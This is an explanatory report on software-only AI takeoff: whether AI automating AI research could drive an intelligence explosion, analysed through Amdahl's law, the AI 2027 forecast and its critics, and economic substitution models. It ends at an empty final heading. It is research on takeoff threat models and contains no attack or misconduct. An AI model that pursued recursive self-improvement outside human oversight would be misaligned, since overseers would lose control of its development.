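# Software-only AI takeoff and the bottlenecks in AI research

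## What is a software-only takeoff, and what goes into AI research?

A software-only takeoff, also called a software intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress without new computer chips. AI systems improve AI software, which makes them more capable researchers, and they then improve the software again. The main objection is that a research project has many stages, from choosing an idea to checking the result, and if AI speeds up only some of them, the others may become bottlenecks that limit overall progress.

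### From Good's machine to a fixed stock of chips

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the paper is also the origin of the idea later writers called the singularity.

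Good's short argument takes a lot for granted. He defines his machine as better than people at everything, so no part of the design work has to wait for a person. He also doesn't say how fast the machines would improve. Each machine designs a better one, but the improvements could get smaller or take longer to find. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which recasts Good's argument as a question of how fast intelligence grows when it is used to produce more intelligence.

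Good also did not separate the machine's design from the hardware it runs on, and most of the current debate depends on that distinction. AI could speed up its own progress through hardware, by designing better chips or helping to build more factories that make them, or through software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a hardware improvement usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once.

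*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest account of a software-only takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought counts nearly everything in an AI system except the chips as software: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the methods for gathering data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts that turns a language model into an agent able to act on a computer. Better software cut the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and Forethought roughly estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. With the same chips, one such doubling lets a lab run twice as many copies of the same model, or train its next model as though it owned twice the hardware. Software can also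 give a model new abilities, and Forethought thinks these gains matter more than efficiency, though they are harder to measure.

No lab actually has a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Assuming a fixed stock isolates the software feedback loop from the hardware one. If software alone can sustain an acceleration, slow chip production would not prevent it, and more hardware would make it easier still. Otherwise, the pace of any takeoff depends on chip factories and power plants.

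### One turn of the research cycle

There is no detailed, widely accepted account of what AI research consists of, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 expert workshop. The report starts with the two main jobs at leading AI companies, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

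Suppose a scientist at an AI lab suspects that a change to the training procedure would let a language model learn mathematics with less computing power. She has a dozen other ideas and can't test them all, so she first chooses which question to pursue. Then she designs an experiment, deciding how small a model can be and still give a trustworthy answer, what to compare it with, and which test to score it on. A person or an AI agent writes the code. The experiment goes into a queue for chips, and once it starts, she can only watch for crashes and wait.

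Interpreting the result takes judgment, because a better score may come from the change itself, from chance, or from a bug that let answers leak into the training data. A gain on a small model can also vanish on a large one, so the lab has to decide whether to repeat the test at greater scale, where each attempt costs more. Colleagues review the code and the evidence. If the change is accepted, the lab adds it to many others in the recipe for its next flagship model and commits its chips to a large training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. The lab then uses the new model internally, often before releasing it to the public, to help with the next round of research questions.

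AI already does much of the middle of this cycle. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A human-run stage is one that waits for a person to do, check or approve something, and at present these stages are mostly at the beginning and end of the cycle.

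### Labor, data and three uses of a chip

The inputs to the cycle are human labor, AI labor, data and compute (computing power). Data once meant mostly text from the internet, but Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of that text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Labs have turned to synthetic (model-generated) data and to practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. Here AI labor makes up for a shortage of data. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for such practice tasks, far more than he could have built alone.

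Compute has three uses that are easy to confuse. Training compute produces the finished model. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas before anyone commits to them. Inference compute runs trained models, whether to answer customers or to power the AI agents that do research.

The large training runs that get most of the public attention account for a small part of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs came to 9.6 percent at OpenAI, and to 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into final runs for released models.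 The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The shares of computation performed may differ from these shares of spending, because failed jobs and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments. The estimates are also very uncertain, but at all three companies, which are very different from one another, most R&D compute spending went to work other than the final runs.

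AI labor is inference compute, so a lab needs more chips, rather than more money for salaries, to add AI researchers. Luke Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices that outside customers pay, which shows how a lab can be said to "hire" them.

AI could supply an enormous amount of research labor. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a lab that has finished a training run can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought calculated in 2025 that the chips able to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer in 2026 could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reaches expert level without costing much more to run than it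 does now. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

That condition may not hold at first. The earliest AI systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what a person does in one second of thought. In that case, Forethought estimates, ten million AI systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers also produces more ideas to test but leaves fewer chips for testing them, unless the lab reserves some for experiments.

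### Full and partial automation

Toner and colleagues define full automation as a state in which AI systems drive the entire research process. Forethought calls systems that make this possible ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". They could do the work of any research worker at a leading AI company who could do the job remotely. This definition excludes technicians who replace broken servers, and perhaps whoever negotiates the building's lease. That is probably the right place to draw the line for a takeoff on existing chips, provided that those chips keep running.

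Everything short of this is partial automation, which ranges from a program that completes a line of code to a lab where people only set goals. One way to place a lab in that range is by its automated task share, the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform without a person. Published figures only approximate this share. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The company's figure for research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. The August figure is far below the May figure for code, even though it was measured three months later, so AI can write most of a lab's code while people are still involved in most of its research.

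The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this distinction. AISI notes that it often means the fully automated process. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) uses it for a process that is already in its early-to-middle part. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

### Faster coding, faster researchers, faster progress

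"AI makes research five times faster" can mean several things, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose that the scientist with the idea about mathematics works forty hours a week and spends ten of them writing code. An agent cuts the ten hours to two. Her coding is now five times as fast. Her week's work, though, takes thirty-two hours where it took forty, so in the same time she gets through 1.25 times as much research. That figure is her researcher speed-up. (Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, generalizes the arithmetic.)

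AI capabilities then improve less than 1.25 times as fast. Progress depends on compute and data as well as research work, and Linch points out that AI assistance speeds up only the research work. It does not by itself supply more chips, and every additional experiment uses the same limited supply. Linch compares this to the wartime bomb project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the bomb in half the time. The overall speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, is therefore smaller than the researcher speed-up. If AI assistance doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made research work far more than twice as fast.

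A lab's models may also improve faster because it is buying chips faster than before, with no help from AI. Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this in its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A company could have agents that write code ten times as fast as its engineers and still fall well short of the threshold.

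### A loop with people in it

Toner and colleagues organized a workshop for people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants kept talking past one another, which the organizers attributed to different pictures of how automation goes. In the first, AI speeds up research by perhaps 20 percent, then tenfold, then a hundredfold as it takes over more of the work, and progress becomes so fast that each hard-to-automate task is soon automated too. In the second, AI takes over just as much of the work, but the discoveries become too small to drive the next round, so capabilities level off. Whether that happens depends on the returns to research, meaning how much improvement a given amount of extra effort produces. In the third, named after Amdahl's law, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to invent new research programs and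 operate the data centers, which keeps overall progress close to human speed. In the fourth, called an "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution from them, so people remain central even though progress may be very rapid.

It is hard to tell from early evidence which view is right. In 2025 AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which one side could take as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a fault in the surrounding software tools that would soon be fixed. Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is possible and argue for urgent preparation, but they acknowledge that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain progress.

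Good's argument doesn't cover research that depends partly on people, because his machine works without them. AI labs will still have human researchers for at least a while. If AI finishes some stages of research in minutes while people do the others at human speed, will each improvement in AI still speed up the next, or will progress stall?

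## How much can speeding up one stage speed up the whole?

Computer engineers ran into this problem in the 1960s. Part of any computation has to run one step after another, and extra processors can't speed up that part. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this argument against enthusiasts who had been predicting for about a decade that single computers were near their limits and that the next big advances would come from connecting many of them.

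Amdahl's evidence was that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in practice were what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a specialized machine might halve the housekeeping but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. If it is halved, 20 of every 100 original instructions still have to run in sequence, so a machine with unlimited processors for everything else runs at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that engineers waste their effort on parallel processing unless they speed up sequential processing by nearly as much.

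### The formula and its ceiling

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name is short. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes to a stage that a new tool makes s times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p. The faster stage takes p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

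As the tool gets faster, p/s shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). For the scientist who spends a quarter of her week writing code, that ceiling is 1.33, not far above the 1.25 she already gets from coding five times as fast.

The table applies the same arithmetic to one 20-day research cycle. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any lab.

| Change | Coding (days) | Waiting for experiments (days) | Human choosing, interpreting and reviewing (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
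|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 12.8 | 1.56 |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.67 |
| Coding 10 times faster, human-run stages 3 times faster | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 8.8 | 2.27 |
| Coding and human-run stages take no time | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.33 |

The first tenfold improvement in coding saves more than seven days and raises the human-run stages from 30 percent of the cycle to 47 percent, even though people work as fast as before. A second one, from 10 times to 100 times, saves less than one day and raises the overall speed-up from 1.56 to 1.66. Cutting the human-run stages from six days to two instead would save four days. Waiting for experiments would then take up about two-thirds of the cycle, and the lab would still need six days for it even if its researchers could think instantly.

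So the bottleneck moves, and people usually then work on removing the new one. Amdahl observed that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in the history of computing, but also that people would already have removed the remaining bottlenecks if that were easy.

### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's formula gives the time needed for a fixed job, but a faster tool often changes the job. John Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reports that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three engineering simulations between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster than one processor would have. The serial share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, and by Amdahl's formula even 0.4 percent should have limited the speed-up to about 200 times.

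Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program stays about the same. He therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem size. If N processors spend a share s′ of that time on serial work, the speed-up is N + (1 − N)s′. For 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.5%, that is about 1,019.

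This reasoning gives a much larger number than Amdahl's when applied to the research cycle. Suppose the scientist still spends eight of every twenty days coding, but a tool makes her ten times as fast at it. In twenty days she does what used to take 80 days of coding and 12 days of other work, or 4.6 times as much as before. That figure is probably far too high, because ten times as much code will usually mean more experiments to run and more results for someone to read, whereas Gustafson's serial work did not grow with the problem. It is a fair guide only if the extra code improves the same experiments, for instance by measuring more things in each run.

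Stages also overlap, because few researchers sit idle while an experiment runs. If the scientist works on a second project during those six days, her output is limited by the 14 days of her own work that each project needs. Faster coding cuts the 14 days to 6.8. Although each project still takes 12.8 days from start to finish, she completes projects about twice as often, provided the lab has enough chips for twice as many experiments.

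She might also use some of the time she saves to think more carefully. Two extra days spent choosing an experiment count as a loss in the formula because they lengthen the cycle. But if they help her avoid a useless experiment, she saves a whole cycle.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

How far a lab can get around the formula in these ways matters most for forecasts of very large speed-ups. The best-known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company's AI systems take over its research and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

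The numbers behind the last stretch come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It gives each milestone a "progress multiplier", which is the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that one week with it is worth, when computing power hardly grows. The multiplier leaves out progress from larger training runs, so it is higher than the overall speed-up. *Takeoff Forecast* also estimates how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next. The last column below is this report's own calculation. It inverts the ceiling in Amdahl's formula to give the largest share of the work that could stay at its old speed if the multiplier came only from doing the same work faster.

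| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Most work that could stay at its old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder on AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the best human researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% |
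| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | | 0.05% |

The human-only times add up to more than a century. With the multipliers, the median forecast for the time from the first milestone to the last is about a year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for bottlenecks. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments still have to run and people still have to discuss the results. Even 5 is a large multiplier, since by Amdahl's formula a hundredfold gain in coding alone would produce it only if coding took up 81 percent of the original time.

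Most of the gain they estimate comes from changes in how the lab works. They think that at present, giving one team all of the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast, since most of the chips would be idle while the team wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the same team might go five times as fast, so the company could concentrate its chips on whatever mattered most. They estimate that this flexibility speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste each contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2. Waste falls because AI coders can catch bugs in advance and stop failed runs early. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Finally, they lower the estimate to account for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share, arrive at 5.8, and settle on 5, which they call a guess.

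### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the blogger Steve Newman, objects mainly to the forecast's later multipliers. It argues that speeding up research more than a thousandfold requires nearly every detail of the process to accelerate. If shorter cycles had to supply the whole gain, a multiplier of 2,000 would cut a 20-day cycle to about 15 minutes. Newman writes that real systems often run into Amdahl's law when engineers try to make them just twice as fast.

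He also thought the forecast oversimplified AI research. Besides designing and running experiments, a lab collects and cleans data, builds evaluations, manages training runs and tests for safety. New areas of use may each need their own experts and their own ways of judging results. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. For example, a lab that can't tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions are good will struggle to improve them quickly, however fast the rest of its work goes.

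Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. They imagine an AI that is extremely good at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out, a task that takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's formula would cap the speed-up at two, but they rightly argue that progress can more than double if the AI picks much better experiments. In the 20-day example, suppose faster coding cuts the cycle to 12.8 days and better choices make each cycle twice as valuable. Progress is then about 3.1 times as fast, above the ceiling of 1.67 for faster coding alone.

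Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, speed and choice, whereas AI research has many parts and a lab can't make up for every slow one by choosing better. Choosing well is also an advanced skill, which he expected AI to learn long after it could run experiments. If so, the best way around the bottleneck would not be available early on, when people are still doing much of the work.

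The total speedup also depends on how far separate improvements multiply. *When Decades Become Days*, from Newman's blog Second Thoughts, shows how a lab could in principle reach a factor of 2,500 by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that would have spoiled half of them, and running each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power, though any one of these steps would be a remarkable achievement.

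Multiplying separate gains may overstate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their separate estimates for a superhuman AI researcher, they got a speedup of 417, which they thought too high. Two estimates that relied mostly on surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24, and they chose 25. One of those surveys had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the effect of having 30 sped-up copies of every colleague. Their direct answers averaged about 5, while their answers about the separate gains multiplied to about 14. The samples are tiny and the questions hypothetical, but multiplying gave the higher figure both times. The gains may overlap, since better design or early stopping adds less to an experiment that a lab has already chosen well.

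### What the milestones already assume

The strongest replies to Newman's post were comments by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed. He expected that mathematics would then advance more than a thousand times faster. Mathematical research, like AI research, involves many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them. So if AI research can't speed up as much, the variety of its tasks isn't the reason. Greenblatt thought the argument for a limit had to be about computing power for experiments.

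Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could also imply a larger speedup. If human research is slow because of one thing that people do badly, an AI that did it well could go faster than anyone expects. Newman answered that no single task holds back AI research to that extent. He gave a hypothetical example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is superb at 150 of them, good at 40 and no help with the other 10, those 10 still make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

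Greenblatt pointed out that this leaves out speed. The scenario's superhuman researchers work 30 times as fast as people, so even if they are only as good as people at the last ten activities, they finish them 30 times sooner, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman was thinking of a task that an AI does so badly that speed and numbers don't help, so people have to keep doing it. For example, many very fast AI researchers might keep choosing bad experiments.

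Such an AI, however, has by definition not reached the milestone. Greenblatt argued that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to outdo human engineers at every pure engineering task, and a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo human researchers at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Newman agreed that his Amdahl argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had read "AI researcher" as a job title, and was startled that Greenblatt thought such a system would need to beat people at nearly everything except vision.

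This answers the objection for human-run stages at multipliers of 25 and above, but it also makes those milestones harder to reach. A lab that still needs people for even one part of the work does not yet have a superhuman AI researcher, and Amdahl's law still applies to it. Greenblatt said Newman's real disagreement seemed to be with the estimate of how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and Newman called this a fairly good description of his objection. Greenblatt thought the scenario's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

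### How the forecast has changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, first moved closer to its critics. Its rebuilt forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, the period when Amdahl's law matters most. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

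In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments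 deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

A speed-up of 1.7 is still at the low end of the range in dispute. By Amdahl's formula, a lab could achieve it even if almost 60 percent of its work went no faster than before, whereas for a speed-up of 25 that share could be at most 4 percent. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) separately objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether AI that excels at research would soon match top experts in every other field. That further step might have to wait for something from outside the lab, such as data from those fields.

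## Why might the scarce input bind harder as AI improves?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks slower things will hold AI back much of the time. His example in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) is medicine. If AI produced good ideas for drugs at ten times the present rate, patients still wouldn't get new drugs ten times as fast, because the US Food and Drug Administration would have to approve them, and its pace would then determine how many reach the market. Firms that adopt new tools slowly, employees who hate AI, or a shortage of energy could also be the obstacle.

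In July 2025 Cowen gave The Economist a more general version of this argument, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. The stronger AI becomes, he said, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". He counted energy, data, regulation, sluggish institutions and human stupidity among these factors.

Cowen says he is about as optimistic about AI technology as the people he hears from, many of whom work on it, but he still guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he gives a similar estimate, with human bottlenecks holding growth to about 2.5 percent.

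### O-rings and cost disease

Part of Cowen's argument comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber O-ring seals, failed in cold weather. Kremer models production as a set of tasks that must all succeed for the product to have its full value. In the model, a worker's skill is the chance of completing a task successfully, and several less skilled workers can't replace one skilled worker.

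Suppose a research project has ten tasks, each with a 90 percent chance of going right, and all ten must go right for the project to succeed. The project then succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If AI does nine of the tasks without error, the project's chance of success rises to 90 percent, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. Care on the tenth task also becomes more valuable. Raising that task's chance of success from 90 to 95 percent would have added about 2 percentage points to the project's chance before, and now adds 5.

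Cowen makes a harsher claim than Kremer, that in some settings the worst performer sets the level of the whole team, as when a basketball team's opponents keep attacking its weakest defender. Once people are the weakest members of a team of AIs, extra intelligence in the AIs is largely wasted. He tells his readers they aren't smart enough to notice directly how much better a future model called o5 would be than OpenAI's o3. This is only partly true in AI research. A scientist may not be able to tell by reading which of two training methods is cleverer, but she can see which produces the higher-scoring model, as long as the test is good.

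Cowen's other source is the "cost disease" that William Baumol described in the 1960s. When machines made farming far more productive, food became cheap and farming's share of the economy shrank. Sectors that were hard to improve came to make up more of the economy, and their slow growth pulled down the average. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Cowen thinks much of the American economy already fits that description, and he has used a university's faculty senate as an example.

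Computers are an example of this effect. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) finds that the share of American business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that in research, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

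### How far plenty can make up for scarcity

A lab can often use more of an abundant input to save some of a scarce one. For example, AI agents could analyze an experiment so thoroughly that a scientist needs only a few minutes to judge it. Amdahl's formula leaves out this kind of substitution because it assumes that the stages of research are fixed. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If AI labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human labor, σ is the percentage by which a lab increases its use of AI relative to people.

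At σ = 0, the lab must use its inputs in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements. The lab uses more AI as the price falls, but AI's share of spending still falls, as happened with computers. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough AI labor could make up for having no people.

The standard way to turn this into a calculation is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which combines the work done on many tasks into one total and keeps σ the same however much of each input there is. Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks, and that people at first divide their time evenly among them. AI then takes over a share α. Let A be the amount of work that AI does on each automated task and H the amount that people do on each remaining task, where 1 is the amount people used to do. Research output, compared with its old level,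 is

output = [α·A^(−k) + (1 − α)·H^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

When σ is between 0 and 1, k is positive, so a task that gets very little work adds a large term inside the brackets. A large total inside the brackets means low output, so one neglected task can keep output low even when the other tasks get plenty of work.

If AI labor becomes unlimited, A^(−k) shrinks to zero and so does the whole first term. What remains is (1 − α)^(−1/k) times H. The researchers whose old tasks AI has taken over can join their colleagues on the others, which raises H to 1/(1 − α). Multiplying the two gives

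highest possible output = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The same expression appears in Jones and Tonetti's model when people are equally productive at every task. The table shows the output a lab could reach with unlimited AI labor, as a multiple of its old output.

| σ | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated | 90% automated, but displaced researchers sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
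| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 | 37 |

With σ near 0 and researchers free to move, these are Amdahl's ceilings. For a lab that has automated 90 percent of its tasks, the ceiling is then 10, but at σ = 0.61 it is 366. So two people who agree that a tenth of the work will always need humans can still differ more than 35-fold over how much that limits research. How strong the bottleneck objection is depends on σ at least as much as on which tasks stay human.

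The high ceilings are also hard to approach, especially with a fixed stock of chips. At σ = 0.5 and 90 percent automation, a 50-fold gain is only half the ceiling, and reaching it requires AI to do 90 times as much work on every automated task as people used to do.

The formula also makes Cowen's remark to The Economist more precise. Suppose σ = 0.5 and half the tasks are automated. When AI and people do equal amounts of work on each of their tasks, 10 percent more work from either raises output by about 5 percent. If AI then does a hundred times as much work, research runs almost twice as fast. But another 10 percent of AI work now adds less than 0.1 percent to output, while 10 percent more human work adds almost 10 percent. The human part binds harder in the sense that nearly all further gains have to come from it.

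### Estimates of σ, and the speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, starting from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. The estimate is 0.3 in one survey of the literature, 0.4 to 0.5 in a recent paper and 0.5 to 0.7 in another. These estimates include cases where a firm moves a whole task from a person to a machine. The formula holds the division of tasks fixed, which must make substitution harder, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits.

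Their first results hold everything else in the economy fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over add nothing elsewhere. The gains are surprisingly small. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, and if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18 percent. In the table, the same assumption divides every figure for 90 percent automation by ten.

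In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy explained why it matters whether displaced workers move to other tasks. If machines take over half the tasks needed for innovation and the displaced workers stay idle, the other half take as long as before and innovation doesn't speed up. If the workers retrain and help with the remaining tasks, innovation goes twice as fast. Besiroglu agreed, but he thought Clancy was making bottlenecks too rigid, and that automation could raise output 10- to 100-fold even if AI never learned a quarter of the tasks. By the ceiling formula, this requires a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, output could grow at most about sevenfold.

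*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review that Besiroglu co-wrote, cites estimates of σ from 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers in the United States. It finds that only much stronger complementarity, with σ below about a third, would block massive increases in output. Jones and Tonetti's value is just under that threshold, so the two sides are fairly close on σ. None of the studies behind these numbers measured how well AI agents replace researchers, and σ for that case could easily fall outside the whole range.

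The ceilings also depend on the automated share of tasks staying fixed. Aghion and colleagues apply the weak-link model to research itself. A single increase in automation produces a one-time gain in ideas, after which the scarce researchers again limit progress. But if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially even if the number of researchers stays the same.

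Something like this may have been happening for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the division of tasks between people and machines had stayed as it was in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, at least 87 percent of the sector's productivity growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. By analogy, better coding agents would matter less to an AI lab than agents that can also choose experiments or review results.

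These historical estimates are less certain than they look. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they themselves call heroic. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, the minimum gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

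The model's projections depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. In simulations Jones presented in May 2026, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 3 percent over several decades if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The March draft of the paper, which has slightly lower figures, assumes σ = 0.3 in both cases. In that draft's fast case, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

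Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of this framework but disputes the speed. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting robots to do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks, so the slow, task-by-task automation of the past century is a poor guide.

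Besiroglu had a similar reply to Clancy, and added that investors target bottlenecks because the profits are there. Once the last hard-to-automate tasks are automated, the productivity gains they were holding back arrive all at once, so a bottleneck may delay very fast growth without preventing it. Clancy answered that the incentive to automate expensive human work has always existed, yet growth stayed at 2 percent.

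### Does the argument carry over to an AI lab?

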